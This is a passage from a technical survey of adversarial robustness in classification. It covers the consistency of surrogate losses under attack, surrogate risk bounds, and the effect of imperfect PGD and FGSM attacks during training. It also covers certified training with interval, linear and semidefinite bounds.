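Frank and Niles-Weed show that the condition is sufficient by using a result from their earlier paper, *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022). They proved there that the lowest robust risk stays the same if the adversary has to move first. An adversary who moves first shifts the inputs of each class by up to ε, and the learner then faces an ordinary classification problem on the shifted data. The optimal shift is the one that is worst for the learner.

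Consider a sequence of classifiers whose robust risk tends to the minimum. In the limit, they minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the optimally shifted data, and the optimal shift is a worst possible attack on them. Since the loss is consistent in the ordinary sense, their ordinary error on that data tends to its minimum. Their robust error could still be high if some other perturbation changed the sign of the score while barely changing the loss, but this requires a score near zero. When the condition holds, a score near zero has an average loss clearly above the minimum for every η, so classifiers with risk close to the minimum produce such scores on almost none of the shifted data.

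### When convex losses are safe anyway

Standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy, which for two classes is convex in the score. How often minimising the loss fails to minimise robust error therefore matters more in practice than whether it can fail. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, answers this exactly for two-class distributions that have a density.

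A classifier can be described by the set of inputs it labels +1, and it is optimal if no classifier has a lower robust error. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), Frank showed that the union and the intersection of two optimal sets are also optimal, but a set that contains the intersection and lies inside the union may not be. Two optimal classifiers are equivalent if all such sets are optimal. For example, optimal classifiers that differ only at points more than ε from any data are equivalent. The optimal classifier is unique in Frank's sense if all optimal classifiers are equivalent.

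The theorem covers convex losses that are consistent in the ordinary sense. For a distribution with a density, such a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when the optimal classifier is unique. On the ball, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal. The classifier that predicts +1 only at the centre lies between them and has a robust error of 100%, so the optimal classifier isn't unique and no convex loss is adversarially consistent. Frank also proves that uniqueness means the inputs whose two labels are equally likely have total probability zero under an optimal shift.

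For two one-dimensional Gaussian classes of equal variance, the optimal classifier is unique exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the centres. With centres at 0.8 and −0.8, minimising a convex loss therefore also minimises robust error for any ε below 0.8. At ε = 1, the adversary can make the two classes identical. A classifier that scores 1/n at every whole number and −1/n everywhere else then has a robust error of 100%, because each perturbation set is an interval of length 2 and so contains scores of both signs. Yet its robust risk tends to the minimum as n grows. If the two Gaussians instead have the same centre but different variances, the optimal classifier is unique for every ε.

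A small ε doesn't guarantee a unique best robust classifier. Frank cites a distribution that has a unique best ordinary classifier but, for every ε above zero, more than one best robust classifier. No one has found general conditions that rule this out, though one hopes it can't happen for well-behaved distributions and small ε.

In one dimension, uniqueness can often be checked directly. Every optimal classifier is equivalent to one whose boundary points are more than 2ε apart, and the candidates are those for which moving a boundary point slightly doesn't change the robust error to first order. There is no general method in higher dimensions, so the condition can't be checked this way for images. Frank also leaves open the case of more than two classes, which includes CIFAR-10.

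Convex losses are also safe when some classifier has zero robust error, for instance when the classes are more than 2ε apart. Meunier and colleagues prove that every loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is then adversarially consistent. The lowest robust risk is then zero, so the organising inequality implies that robust error approaches zero as robust risk does.

Another remedy is to choose the threshold, the score at which the answer changes from −1 to +1, after training. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Li and Telgarsky proved a bound for convex losses in 2023 that applies when the learner can choose this threshold. On the ball, a threshold of 2/n turns fₙ into a constant classifier with a robust error of 50%.

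### How fast robust error falls

Consistency concerns the limit in which the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. A training run stops above that minimum, so one also needs to know how much robust error can remain at that point. A surrogate risk bound limits the excess error in terms of the excess risk of the surrogate. The excess error is the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error.

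Without an adversary, the excess error is at most the excess hinge risk. For logistic loss, the bound is weaker and scales with the square root of the excess logistic risk. With logarithms to base 2, an excess logistic risk of 0.01 allows an excess error of about 0.12.

Under attack, the ramp loss has the same guarantee as hinge loss has without an adversary:

excess robust error ≤ excess robust ramp risk

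Frank and Niles-Weed prove this in a few lines. They replace any classifier's scores with ρ and −ρ, keeping the signs. The ramp loss is then 0 at every correct answer and 1 at every mistake, so the classifier's robust ramp risk equals its robust error. This means the lowest robust ramp risk is no higher than the lowest robust error. It is also no lower, because the ramp loss is never below the mistake count. Subtracting this common minimum from both sides of the organising inequality gives the bound. The factor is 1 for every ρ, so the width of the ramp matters only when data are limited.

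*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* proves a bound for many more losses. Let C*(η) be the least value of C(η, a) over all scores a. Suppose that, under some optimal shift, the probability of label +1 is always at least α away from ½, and that C*(½ − α) is below φ(0). Then

excess robust error ≤ (3 + √5)/2 × (excess robust risk) / (φ(0) − C*(½ − α))

For adversarially consistent losses, α = 0 is enough, so the bound holds for every distribution. The ramp loss has φ(0) = 1 and C*(½) = ½, which gives a factor of 3 + √5, or about 5.24. If the excess risk is 0.03, this bound limits the excess robust error to 0.16, while the sharper bound limits it to 0.03.

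The constant (3 + √5)/2, about 2.62, comes from choosing a cut-off β > 0 that balances two cases in the proof. Both cases concern the difficult examples, which the classifier gets right at their optimally shifted position but wrong at some other point of their perturbation set. If the score at the shifted position is at least β in size, the loss there is at most φ(β), while the loss at the wrong point is at least φ(0), so the loss under the worst attack exceeds the loss under the optimal shift by at least φ(0) − φ(β). If the score is smaller than β, it is too close to zero to minimise the average loss there. Either way, the surrogate has some excess risk that can be used to bound the error from these examples.

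For hinge loss, the factor in the bound is about 1.31/α. This is about 5.24 at α = ¼, about 131 at α = 0.01, and infinite at α = 0, where hinge loss can fail. If some classifier has zero robust error, the factor for any loss is 1/φ(0), which is 1 for hinge loss and 1.44 for logistic loss with natural logarithms.

The remaining case is a convex loss on a distribution where the optimal classifier is unique but η comes arbitrarily close to ½ under the optimal shift. The bound then depends on H(z), the share of shifted inputs whose η is within z of ½ (smoothed upwards where necessary to make it concave). For hinge loss and an excess robust risk of z, the excess robust error is at most

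z + 6·√(2e · H · ln(1/(2H))), with H evaluated at z/6

when z is small. Suppose η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that H(z) = 2z. To guarantee an excess robust error of at most 0.1, the excess hinge risk must be below about 0.000013. With the ramp loss, an excess risk of 0.1 is enough. Some of this difference may come from the proof, since Frank calls the factors of 6 an artefact and leaves open whether any of the bounds are the best possible.

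Three one-dimensional examples show where each bound applies. In the first, the negative class is uniform on [−1 − δ, −δ] and the positive class is uniform on [δ, 1 + δ]. For ε up to δ, a classifier with its boundary at zero has no robust error, and the factor is 1/φ(0). The second example uses the same intervals, but the label is +1 with probability ¼ on the left and ¾ on the right. For ε up to δ, leaving the data unchanged is an optimal shift, so α = ¼ and the factor for hinge loss is 5.24.

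The third example has two Gaussians of equal variance, with centres at most √2 standard deviations apart. While ε is less than half the distance between the centres, the optimal shift moves each centre towards the other by ε. Inputs near the midpoint have η close to ½, so no positive α works, and only the bound with H applies to convex losses. With a standard deviation of 1 and centres at ±0.7, the share of shifted inputs whose η lies within 0.05 of ½ is 14% at ε = 0.2 and 68% at ε = 0.6. The bound gets worse as ε approaches 0.7, and convex losses are inconsistent when ε is 0.7 or more.

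### Restricted classes of models

All these results allow the classifier to be any function, but training searches a limited class H, such as linear classifiers or networks of a fixed size. A loss is H-consistent if driving its robust risk to its minimum over H also drives robust error to its minimum over H.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed in 2020 that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. This fits the failure of the short weight vector on the ball. In 2021, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues extended the negative result to nonlinear classes and showed that calibration no longer guarantees consistency when the class is restricted.

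Meunier and colleagues object that both groups count a score of zero as a mistake for either label. Under this convention, convex losses fail even without an adversary. If both labels are equally likely at a single input, a score of zero minimises the convex loss but has an error rate of 100%, when 50% is possible. This contradicts the classical theorem, so the objection is fair. But convex losses still fail under attack without this convention, because fₙ is never zero.

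Minimising the ramp loss can also fail to minimise robust error when the class is restricted. Suppose H contains only two classifiers and ρ = 1. The first is right at every permitted perturbation, but its worst margin on each example is 0.1, so its robust ramp risk is 0.9. The second has a margin of at least 1 throughout the perturbation sets of 80% of examples and is wrong on the other 20%, so its robust ramp risk is 0.2. Minimising the ramp risk selects the second classifier, which has a robust error of 20%, although the first has none. The proof of the ramp bound fails here because it replaces the scores by ρ and −ρ, and the resulting classifier isn't in H.

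Within a class, the organising inequality gives only

excess robust error ≤ excess robust risk + (lowest robust risk in H − lowest robust error in H)

where both excesses are relative to the best in H. In the example, the bracket is 0.2, and no amount of training reduces it. Multiplying the first classifier's scores by ten would solve the problem, but the weight limits that keep complexity bounds small may forbid this. Lowering ρ to 0.1 would work too, but then the sampling terms grow.

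Awasthi, Mao and colleagues later refined the extra term in the H-consistency bounds they introduced in 2022. In these bounds, the term is the difference between the lowest risk in H and the risk achievable by choosing the best member of H separately for each input. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved such a bound in 2023 for a variant of the robust ramp loss, and Frank and Niles-Weed credit them with showing that the ramp loss is H-consistent for typical classes.

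### Splitting robust error into natural and boundary error

TRADES, the training method that Carmon and colleagues used with unlabelled images, applies the surrogate differently. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2019, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the error on unaltered inputs. Boundary error is the probability that the classifier is correct at x but wrong somewhere in B(x). In the earlier Gaussian example with centres at distance 3 from the origin, boundary error accounts for about 2.1 percentage points of the best classifier's 2.3% robust error.

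Each part gets its own surrogate. The ordinary surrogate risk bound covers the natural error. A boundary error requires f(x) and f(x′) to have opposite signs for some x′ in B(x), so their product is at most zero and φ of it is at least 1, provided φ(0) ≥ 1. For hinge loss and any λ > 0, this gives

robust error − lowest natural error ≤ excess natural hinge risk + average of max over x′ in B(x) of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

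The second term, like the stability part of Zhai and colleagues' split, needs no labels.

This bound accounts for the ball correctly. With λ = 1, a constant score of 1 makes both terms on the right zero, while fₙ makes the second term slightly more than 1. However, the left side measures robust error relative to the lowest natural error, not the lowest robust error. In the Gaussian example, even the lowest robust error is 2.1 points above the lowest natural error, so the bound cannot show that a classifier is close to the robust optimum.

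In practice, TRADES replaces the second term with a divergence between the class probabilities predicted at x and at x′. This version fails on the ball. For n = 1,000, fₙ predicts probabilities of 0.50025 and 0.49975 for the positive class, and the divergence between them is about 0.0000005. The cross-entropy on unaltered inputs is also almost at its minimum, so the training objective is nearly minimal even though the robust error is 100%.

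## What is lost when training uses an imperfect attack?

An imperfect attack makes the training loss lower than the true worst-case loss, and the inner gap, Gₙ(f), measures this shortfall. The attack can also move the model's weights in the wrong direction. The organising inequality has no term for this effect, because it applies to whatever classifier training produces. A large inner gap can do little harm, though, as when an attack returns a mildly misclassified point instead of the worst one, because that point still shows that the classifier fails on the example.

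### Why training relies on gradient attacks

A network's loss has many local peaks, so a gradient search may not reach the highest one. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) calls solving this problem exactly computationally intractable. Training needs a solution for every example at every update, but according to *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), exact methods at that time could take several hours or more for a single example, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units.

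Image classifiers therefore train against FGSM or PGD, whose losses can only understate the worst case. Written out, one step of PGD is

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α·sign(∇ₓℓ(f(xᵏ), y)))

Here α is the step size and Π projects back into B(x). For the ℓ∞ attack, this projection clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. FGSM takes one such step from x with α = ε.

### What Danskin's theorem permits

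To update the weights θ, training needs the gradient of the worst-case loss, but the worst input itself changes with θ. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, deals with this. Suppose the perturbation set is closed and bounded, and the loss is continuous with a continuous gradient in θ. As θ moves in a direction γ, the worst-case loss then changes at the rate

max over worst inputs x* of γ·∇_θ ℓ(θ, x*)

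If there is only one worst input x*, the worst-case loss is differentiable, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at x* with x* held fixed. An algorithm can therefore find x* and then differentiate as usual.

Adversarial training of ReLU networks doesn't meet these conditions, because ReLU has a kink at zero and so the loss isn't differentiable everywhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cites a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires an exact worst input, and warns that using any other input can produce no update. For example, PGD might stop where the margin is above 1 and the hinge loss is zero, while the margin is negative elsewhere in B(x). The gradient is then zero, so the example contributes nothing to training even though the classifier fails on it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation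 Models* (2019) also accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to inexact attacks, but notes that training with them works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

Mądry and colleagues defended inexact attacks by applying the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the attack's output is the worst point. A small enough step then lowers the loss at that point, but the loss elsewhere in B(x) may still rise.

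Even with an exact attack, a training step can raise the worst-case loss when several perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary of the theorem that the gradient at any worst input gives a descent direction if it isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refutes this with a counterexample. A simple version has one weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a worst perturbation. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and training lowers θ below 0, which raises the worst-case loss however small the step.

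In this example θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have lowered the loss. But a gradient step can also raise the worst-case loss when a different step would lower it. Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbed inputs tie for the worst loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of −η(2, 1) lowers the loss at the first input by 5η but raises it at the second by η, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering only the second weight by η would reduce both losses by η.

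Latorre and colleagues propose a method for finding such a direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it collects several adversarial examples and looks for the best weighted average of their gradients. Here the shortest weighted average is ⅓(2, 1) + ⅔(−1, 1) = (0, 1), which gives the direction that lowers both losses.

Exact ties may be rare, but a near tie has the same effect when the step is large enough. If the two losses are 1.00 and 0.99, any η above 0.01 raises the worst-case loss. Near ties seem to be common. In a lecture, Volkan Cevher showed that attacks started from different points reach perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses.

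Training can still succeed when a step raises the worst-case loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that if the loss is convex in the weights, the gradient at any worst input is a subgradient. Subgradient steps sometimes raise the loss, but small enough steps still bring the weights closer to the optimum. Networks aren't convex in their weights, so this is only a hint about why ordinary PGD training works. In Latorre and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, their method made networks robust faster early in training when the networks had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch. With ReLU and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and they acknowledge that current theory can't explain this.

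Large responses can also prevent convergence. Suppose the learner and the attacker take turns choosing the best θ and δ between −1 and 1 for the loss θδ. The attacker plays 1, the learner answers −1, the attacker switches to −1, and the learner switches to 1. They cycle forever with a worst-case loss of 1, although θ = 0 would give 0. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that such alternation may fail to converge even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model, although the game has a unique equilibrium whose classifier is robust. If the learner instead takes small steps on θδ, θ stays within about one step of zero.

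### How the attack's error enters a convergence bound

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how far an attack is from finishing its search. If the attack on x returns x̂, their first-order stationarity measure is

c(x̂) = max over x′ in B(x) of (x′ − x̂)·∇ₓℓ(x̂) = ε‖∇ₓℓ(x̂)‖₁ − (x̂ − x)·∇ₓℓ(x̂)

where the second form is for the ℓ∞ attack. This is how much more the loss would rise within B(x) if it followed a straight line from x̂. It is zero if the gradient vanishes, or if every coordinate has already moved by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

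In the three-coordinate example, the gradient of the hinge loss is (−0.5, 0.3, −0.2), so the first term is 0.1. The lazy attack moves only the first coordinate and raises the loss by 0.05. This leaves c = 0.05, which equals the inner gap because the loss is linear over this range. If the loss is concave in the input, c is at least as large as the gap. But for a network, c can be zero at a low local maximum or in a flat region, even though an input elsewhere has a much higher loss.

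Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test images with 10-step PGD and sorted the results into 20 groups by c. The network's accuracy was lower in groups with smaller c. They also trained networks with several PGD step sizes. The training losses were almost the same, but the more robust networks had more values of c near zero. The loss at the attack's outputs was therefore a poor measure of how good the attack was.

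*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) treats poor convergence by this measure as a sign of a rugged loss surface. For a one-dimensional input, it shows that if PGD has enough steps to reach the edge of B(x) but c is still above zero, the steps can't all have gone in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues then bound the gradient of the empirical robust risk. If c never exceeds δ, then over T updates

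average of ‖∇Rₙ‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2K²δ/μ

Here σ² bounds the variance of the mini-batch gradients, Δ is the gap between the initial risk and its minimum, and L bounds how quickly the gradient of the risk changes with the weights. K bounds how quickly the weight gradient changes with the input, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves downwards in the input. More updates shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from the attack.

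The second term follows from strong concavity, the assumption that the loss curves downwards everywhere in B(x) at a rate of at least μ. The attack's output is then within √(δ/μ) of the true worst input, so the weight gradient is off by at most K√(δ/μ). Squaring this gives K²δ/μ, and the proof adds a factor of 2. Making the remaining gradient ten times smaller requires making c a hundred times smaller.

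Strong concavity also rules out ties, since such a loss has only one peak. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by linking it to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the worst distribution near the data. But cross-entropy is convex in the input for a linear classifier, so even the simplest model violates the assumption. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, so cross-entropy is convex on each region too. The bound therefore describes how attack error would accumulate under favourable conditions, which don't hold for the networks in the experiments. Even where the bound applies, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss.

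### A guarantee relative to the attack

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) do not assume that the loss is concave in the input. They prove that if a ReLU network is wide enough, gradient descent brings the attack loss Aₙ(f) to within a chosen tolerance of the lowest empirical robust risk achievable near the initial weights. The result holds for any attack, even one whose output changes discontinuously with the weights.

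The proof uses the fact that a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near their starting values. For any fixed perturbed inputs, a convex loss is then almost convex in the weights. If W* is the most robust set of weights in this neighbourhood, its loss on whatever inputs the attack produces is at most its empirical robust risk. By an argument from online learning, where an opponent chooses a new loss each round, gradient descent can't do much worse on average than W*. So in at least one round, Aₙ(f) is at most slightly above that risk.

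The theorem doesn't limit the inner gap. If the attack returns every input unchanged, the theorem still holds, but it then describes ordinary training, which can produce a classifier with no robustness. Gao and colleagues write in the abstract that adversarial training "finds a robust classifier", but they concede in the discussion that the guarantee covers only the attack used in training.

The required width also grows as the inverse seventh power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance requires a network 128 times as wide. Their proof that robust weights exist near the starting point generally requires a width exponential in the number of input dimensions d. They also show that a class able to fit every labelling of n well-separated points robustly must have a VC dimension of at least order nd, whereas order n log n is enough to fit only the points themselves. The capacity that lowers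 the training loss can therefore make it harder to bound the sampling error.

### When the attack maximises the wrong quantity

A perfect search can still miss a mistake if it maximises cross-entropy. With two classes this can't happen, because cross-entropy falls as the margin rises, so the point with the highest loss also has the lowest margin. With three classes it can. Suppose the first class is correct and the attack can choose between two points:

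| Predicted probabilities | Prediction | Cross-entropy (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | correct | 1.56 |
| 0.49, 0.51, 0.00 | wrong | 1.03 |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy returns the first point, so the inner gap is zero even though the attack has missed the adversarial example. The ten-class example in the first section shows the same effect with a larger difference in loss.

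Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the lead of a wrong class over the correct one. The attack searches for the perturbation that maximises this lead for each wrong class, then keeps the one with the largest lead. In the example, the best wrong class trails by 0.03 in natural log-probability at the first point and leads by 0.04 at the second, so the attack chooses the second. An exact search of this kind always finds a misclassified point if B(x) contains one.

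The learner still minimises cross-entropy at the chosen point, but the attacker no longer maximises it, so the game is non-zero-sum. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues found that robust overfitting occurred when they trained with PGD on cross-entropy, but not when they used their method. However, their method needs a separate search for each wrong class, which means nine searches per example on CIFAR-10. The lead of a wrong class is also hard to maximise for a deep network, so the search remains imperfect even though the method corrects the attacker's objective.

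Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, also object to maximising cross-entropy, but they study two classes, where cross-entropy is largest at the worst inputs. Their attacker maximises −ln(1 + e^m) instead of the cross-entropy ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Both fall as m rises, so both have the same worst inputs, but their slopes differ. At a margin of 5, the slope has size 0.007 for cross-entropy and 0.993 for the new loss. Their version of PGD takes steps proportional to the gradient, so with cross-entropy it would barely move from a confidently classified input. PGD that uses only the gradient's signs would take the same steps with either loss.

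With this change, the attack provably converges for a two-layer network with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a factor α instead of replacing them with zero. If some perturbation fools the network by a sufficient amount, PGD, given enough steps, finds one with a margin of at most about 1.1. The network may still classify the perturbed input correctly. But training makes such low margins rare among the attack's outputs, so inputs on which an adversary could fool the network by that sufficient amount must be rare too.

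Each training update uses a fresh example, so the result bounds error on new data with no unknown inner gap. It assumes that a linear classifier separates the classes with a margin γ larger than the attack size ν. The number of examples needed grows as 1/(γ − ν)², so training against an attack half the size of the margin takes roughly four times as many examples as training without an attack. Mianjy and Arora point out that a linear classifier would be enough for such data.

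The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that fool the network only slightly, unless α = 1 and the network is linear. Mianjy and Arora add that choosing smaller weights for the last layer can make the excluded range as small as desired, but this is less useful because the network's scores shrink in the same proportion. In their experiments, changing the attacker's loss had no significant effect on test performance.

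### How single-step training collapses

FGSM needs one gradient computation per example, while 10-step PGD needs ten. Training against FGSM can work for a while, but then accuracy against PGD can fall from perhaps 40 or 50% to almost zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy against FGSM stays high. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this in 2020 and called it catastrophic overfitting. The name is a little misleading, since the network fails against PGD on its training examples too. More examples of the same kind wouldn't make FGSM better at finding adversarial perturbations.

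FGSM works well if the loss rises in a straight line across the perturbation set. Suppose instead that an input has one coordinate and the hinge loss after a fraction t of the full step is

0.5 + 6t − 6t²

The loss starts at 0.5 with a slope of 6. It peaks at 2 halfway through the full step, where the classifier is wrong, and returns to 0.5 at the end, where a straight line with the initial slope would reach 6.5. FGSM returns the end point, which leaves an inner gap of 1.5. PGD with steps of ε/4 reaches the peak in two steps. Wang and colleagues' measure would detect FGSM's failure, since c is 12 at FGSM's output and zero at the peak.

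Training can create such a surface because lowering the loss at the points FGSM reaches reduces Aₙ(f), whether or not the classifier becomes robust. Some later remedies are designed to keep the gradient similar throughout the perturbation set, while others add more random noise before the FGSM step.

### When weaker examples help

FGSM can still be useful at the start of training. Wang and colleagues used it for the first 20 of 120 epochs and PGD for the rest, and the resulting network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They suggest that very hard examples make a network learn overly complex features too early.

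They built a training schedule on this idea. PGD stops working on an example once c falls below a threshold, which declines from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with PGD training by Mądry and colleagues and with an earlier schedule that gradually increases the number of PGD steps. All three used a large network and ε = 8/255:

| Training method | Accuracy under FGSM | 20-step PGD | C&W |
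|---|---|---|---|
| PGD throughout | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Gradually more PGD steps | 57.2% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Threshold on c | 63.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

Under C&W, a 30-step attack with a different objective, the threshold method's advantage shrinks to half a point, from 7 points under FGSM, and the earlier schedule does worse than ordinary PGD training. These 2019 results support starting with weaker examples, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the test attack. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) also notes that testing with PGD on cross-entropy can substantially overestimate robustness.

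*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) weakens the attack only after it has succeeded. Its method, friendly adversarial training, looks for the misclassified point with the lowest loss, subject to a minimum confidence in the wrong answer. If it finds no misclassified point, it uses the point with the highest loss it can find. In practice, PGD stops when the network first makes a mistake, or a few steps later. As the network becomes harder to fool, the attack takes more steps.

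Zhang and colleagues argue that the strongest perturbations push examples of one class deep into the region of another, making the classes hard to separate. They tested this on two CIFAR-10 classes with an eight-layer network. Under 20-step PGD, the seventh-layer outputs for the two classes overlapped heavily, but they overlapped much less when PGD stopped as soon as the network misclassified the example. They report that training with the early-stopped attack gives better accuracy on unaltered images than standard adversarial training, with competitive robust accuracy and less computation.

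Robust error depends only on whether B(x) contains a misclassified point, so an attack can be useful without finding the worst one. Suppose the misclassified points in B(x) have base-2 cross-entropy losses between 1.1 and 6. Stopping at 1.1 leaves an inner gap of 4.9, but both losses are above 1, so either is large enough to count the mistake in an upper bound on robust error. If the search finds a mistake whenever there is one, the average loss at its outputs is at least the share of training examples on which an adversary can succeed, and bounding robust error on the training set doesn't require the inner gap. An attack can also miss a mistake when the inner gap is zero, as it did in the three-class example.

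*MMA Training* (2018) gives another reason to use mild mistakes by showing that minimising the loss at the nearest misclassified point can increase an example's distance from the decision boundary. Both methods still depend on finding a mistake. If early-stopped PGD finds none, it runs for its full number of steps and can miss the same adversarial examples as ordinary PGD.

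## What is gained and lost by training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss?

Training on an upper bound guarantees a low worst-case loss at every training point where the bound is low, but it usually reduces accuracy, because the bound counts attacks that no adversary can carry out. Training on interval bounds, the loosest of the common kinds, often produces better networks than training on tighter bounds, so looseness alone doesn't determine how good the trained network is.

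### Interval bounds on a small network

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2.5 − S(x), where S(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let the training example be x = (0, 0) with label +1, and let the adversary shift each coordinate by up to 1. S equals 2x₁ when both units are on and x₁ + |x₂| when only one is on, so S is at most 2. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.5, which means the classifier is robust at this point, and the worst-case hinge loss is also 0.5.

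Going through the cases like this is hopeless for a large network, because every extra hidden unit can double their number. Interval bound propagation instead encloses each quantity in an interval. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper on certified training, all recent leading methods build on it. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, an interval with centre μ and radius r becomes one with

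centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of the interval.

In the example, each input has centre 0 and radius 1, so each hidden unit receives a value in [−2, 2] and outputs one in [0, 2]. S therefore lies in [0, 4], the margin is at least −1.5, and the hinge loss is at most 2.5. Every interval contains all the values that can occur, so the final bound is never too low. It is loose because S = 4 would require x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to both equal 2, but the first equals 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1).

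### Linear and semidefinite bounds

Linear relaxations keep track of the inputs that hidden units share. Suppose a unit receives a value z between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of ReLU's graph over the interval. In the example, λ is ½, so each unit outputs at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two bounds cancels x₂ and gives S ≤ x₁ + 2, so S ≤ 3. In a deeper network, the method substitutes such lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the inputs.

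Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, work through the same hidden layer with this relaxation, which they call DeepZ. The CROWN relaxation has the same upper line, but its lower line is 0 when −l is larger than u and z when u is larger. If a unit's interval doesn't cross zero, ReLU is linear there and both relaxations are exact. Most of the looseness therefore comes from units whose intervals cross zero, and it grows with the width of those intervals.

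*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* derived a semidefinite bound on how fast the score can change in networks with a single hidden layer. The rate of change depends on which units are on and on the direction in which each coordinate moves, so finding the exact maximum requires searching all combinations of signs. The relaxation replaces products of signs with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal entries are at most 1. Every table of products of signs is such a matrix, so the relaxed maximum, which a convex solver can find, is at least as large as the exact one. In the example, the relaxation gives S ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

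| Method | Largest S | Smallest margin | Largest hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Semidefinite | 2.41 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Linear | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Interval | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

Only the semidefinite bound proves that the classifier is robust here. At x = (−3, 0), however, the interval and linear bounds are tighter. They correctly give S = 0 because both units stay off throughout the perturbation set. The semidefinite bound gives 2.41 because it covers every pattern of active units, including patterns that can't occur near this input.

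*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, notes that interval methods are more general, while convex relaxations are usually tighter. It adds that until very recently, both could handle only a narrow range of network architectures.

### What the guarantee is worth

A certified hinge loss below 1 on a training point proves that no permitted attack on that point succeeds, so when the average certified loss over the training set is low, mainly the sampling error remains to be bounded.

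Certifying fresh test images removes the complexity term as well. With 10,000 test images not used in training or tuning, the robust error is at most the share of them the verifier couldn't certify plus 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

Adversarial training seldom produces networks that relaxation-based methods can certify. Jovanović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with PGD at ε = 0.3. It withstood PGD on 91.0% of test images, but the best of their five relaxations could certify only 11.9%. The share of images on which the network is truly robust could be anywhere between these two figures. When they trained the same architecture on the certified bounds, they could certify between 69.8% and 86.8% of images, depending on the relaxation.

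The drawback of training on an upper bound is that it restricts the model. If 2·ReLU(x₁) replaces S in the small network, the largest value is still 2, so the true worst-case loss at (0, 0) stays at 0.5, but the interval bound on the loss falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Interval training therefore favours the second network, even though it ignores x₂. Because the radius grows through |W|, the interval loss penalises large weights even where their effects cancel. This regularises the model more than robustness requires.

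*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that certified networks generally do far worse on unaltered data than ordinary ones. They also trail on robustness. Jovanović and colleagues report that, on the CIFAR-10 leaderboards of the time, the best certified accuracy was more than 25 points below the best robust accuracy measured by attacks.

### Bounds built for generalisation proofs

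For two classes and ℓ∞ attacks, the tree loss of Khim and Loh, which gives the adversary a separate perturbation for every path through the network, equals the interval loss. The signs of the later weights on each path determine whether the adversary wants the first-layer unit to be high or low, and interval propagation uses the corresponding end of that unit's interval. Interval propagation needs only one pass, however many paths there are, because all paths that need the same end of a unit share one value.

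Khim and Loh's sample bound covers networks trained on interval bounds. Its complexity term contains the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit in each layer. The same sums limit how much the interval radius can grow from one layer to the next, so weights that keep the intervals narrow also tend to keep the sampling error small.

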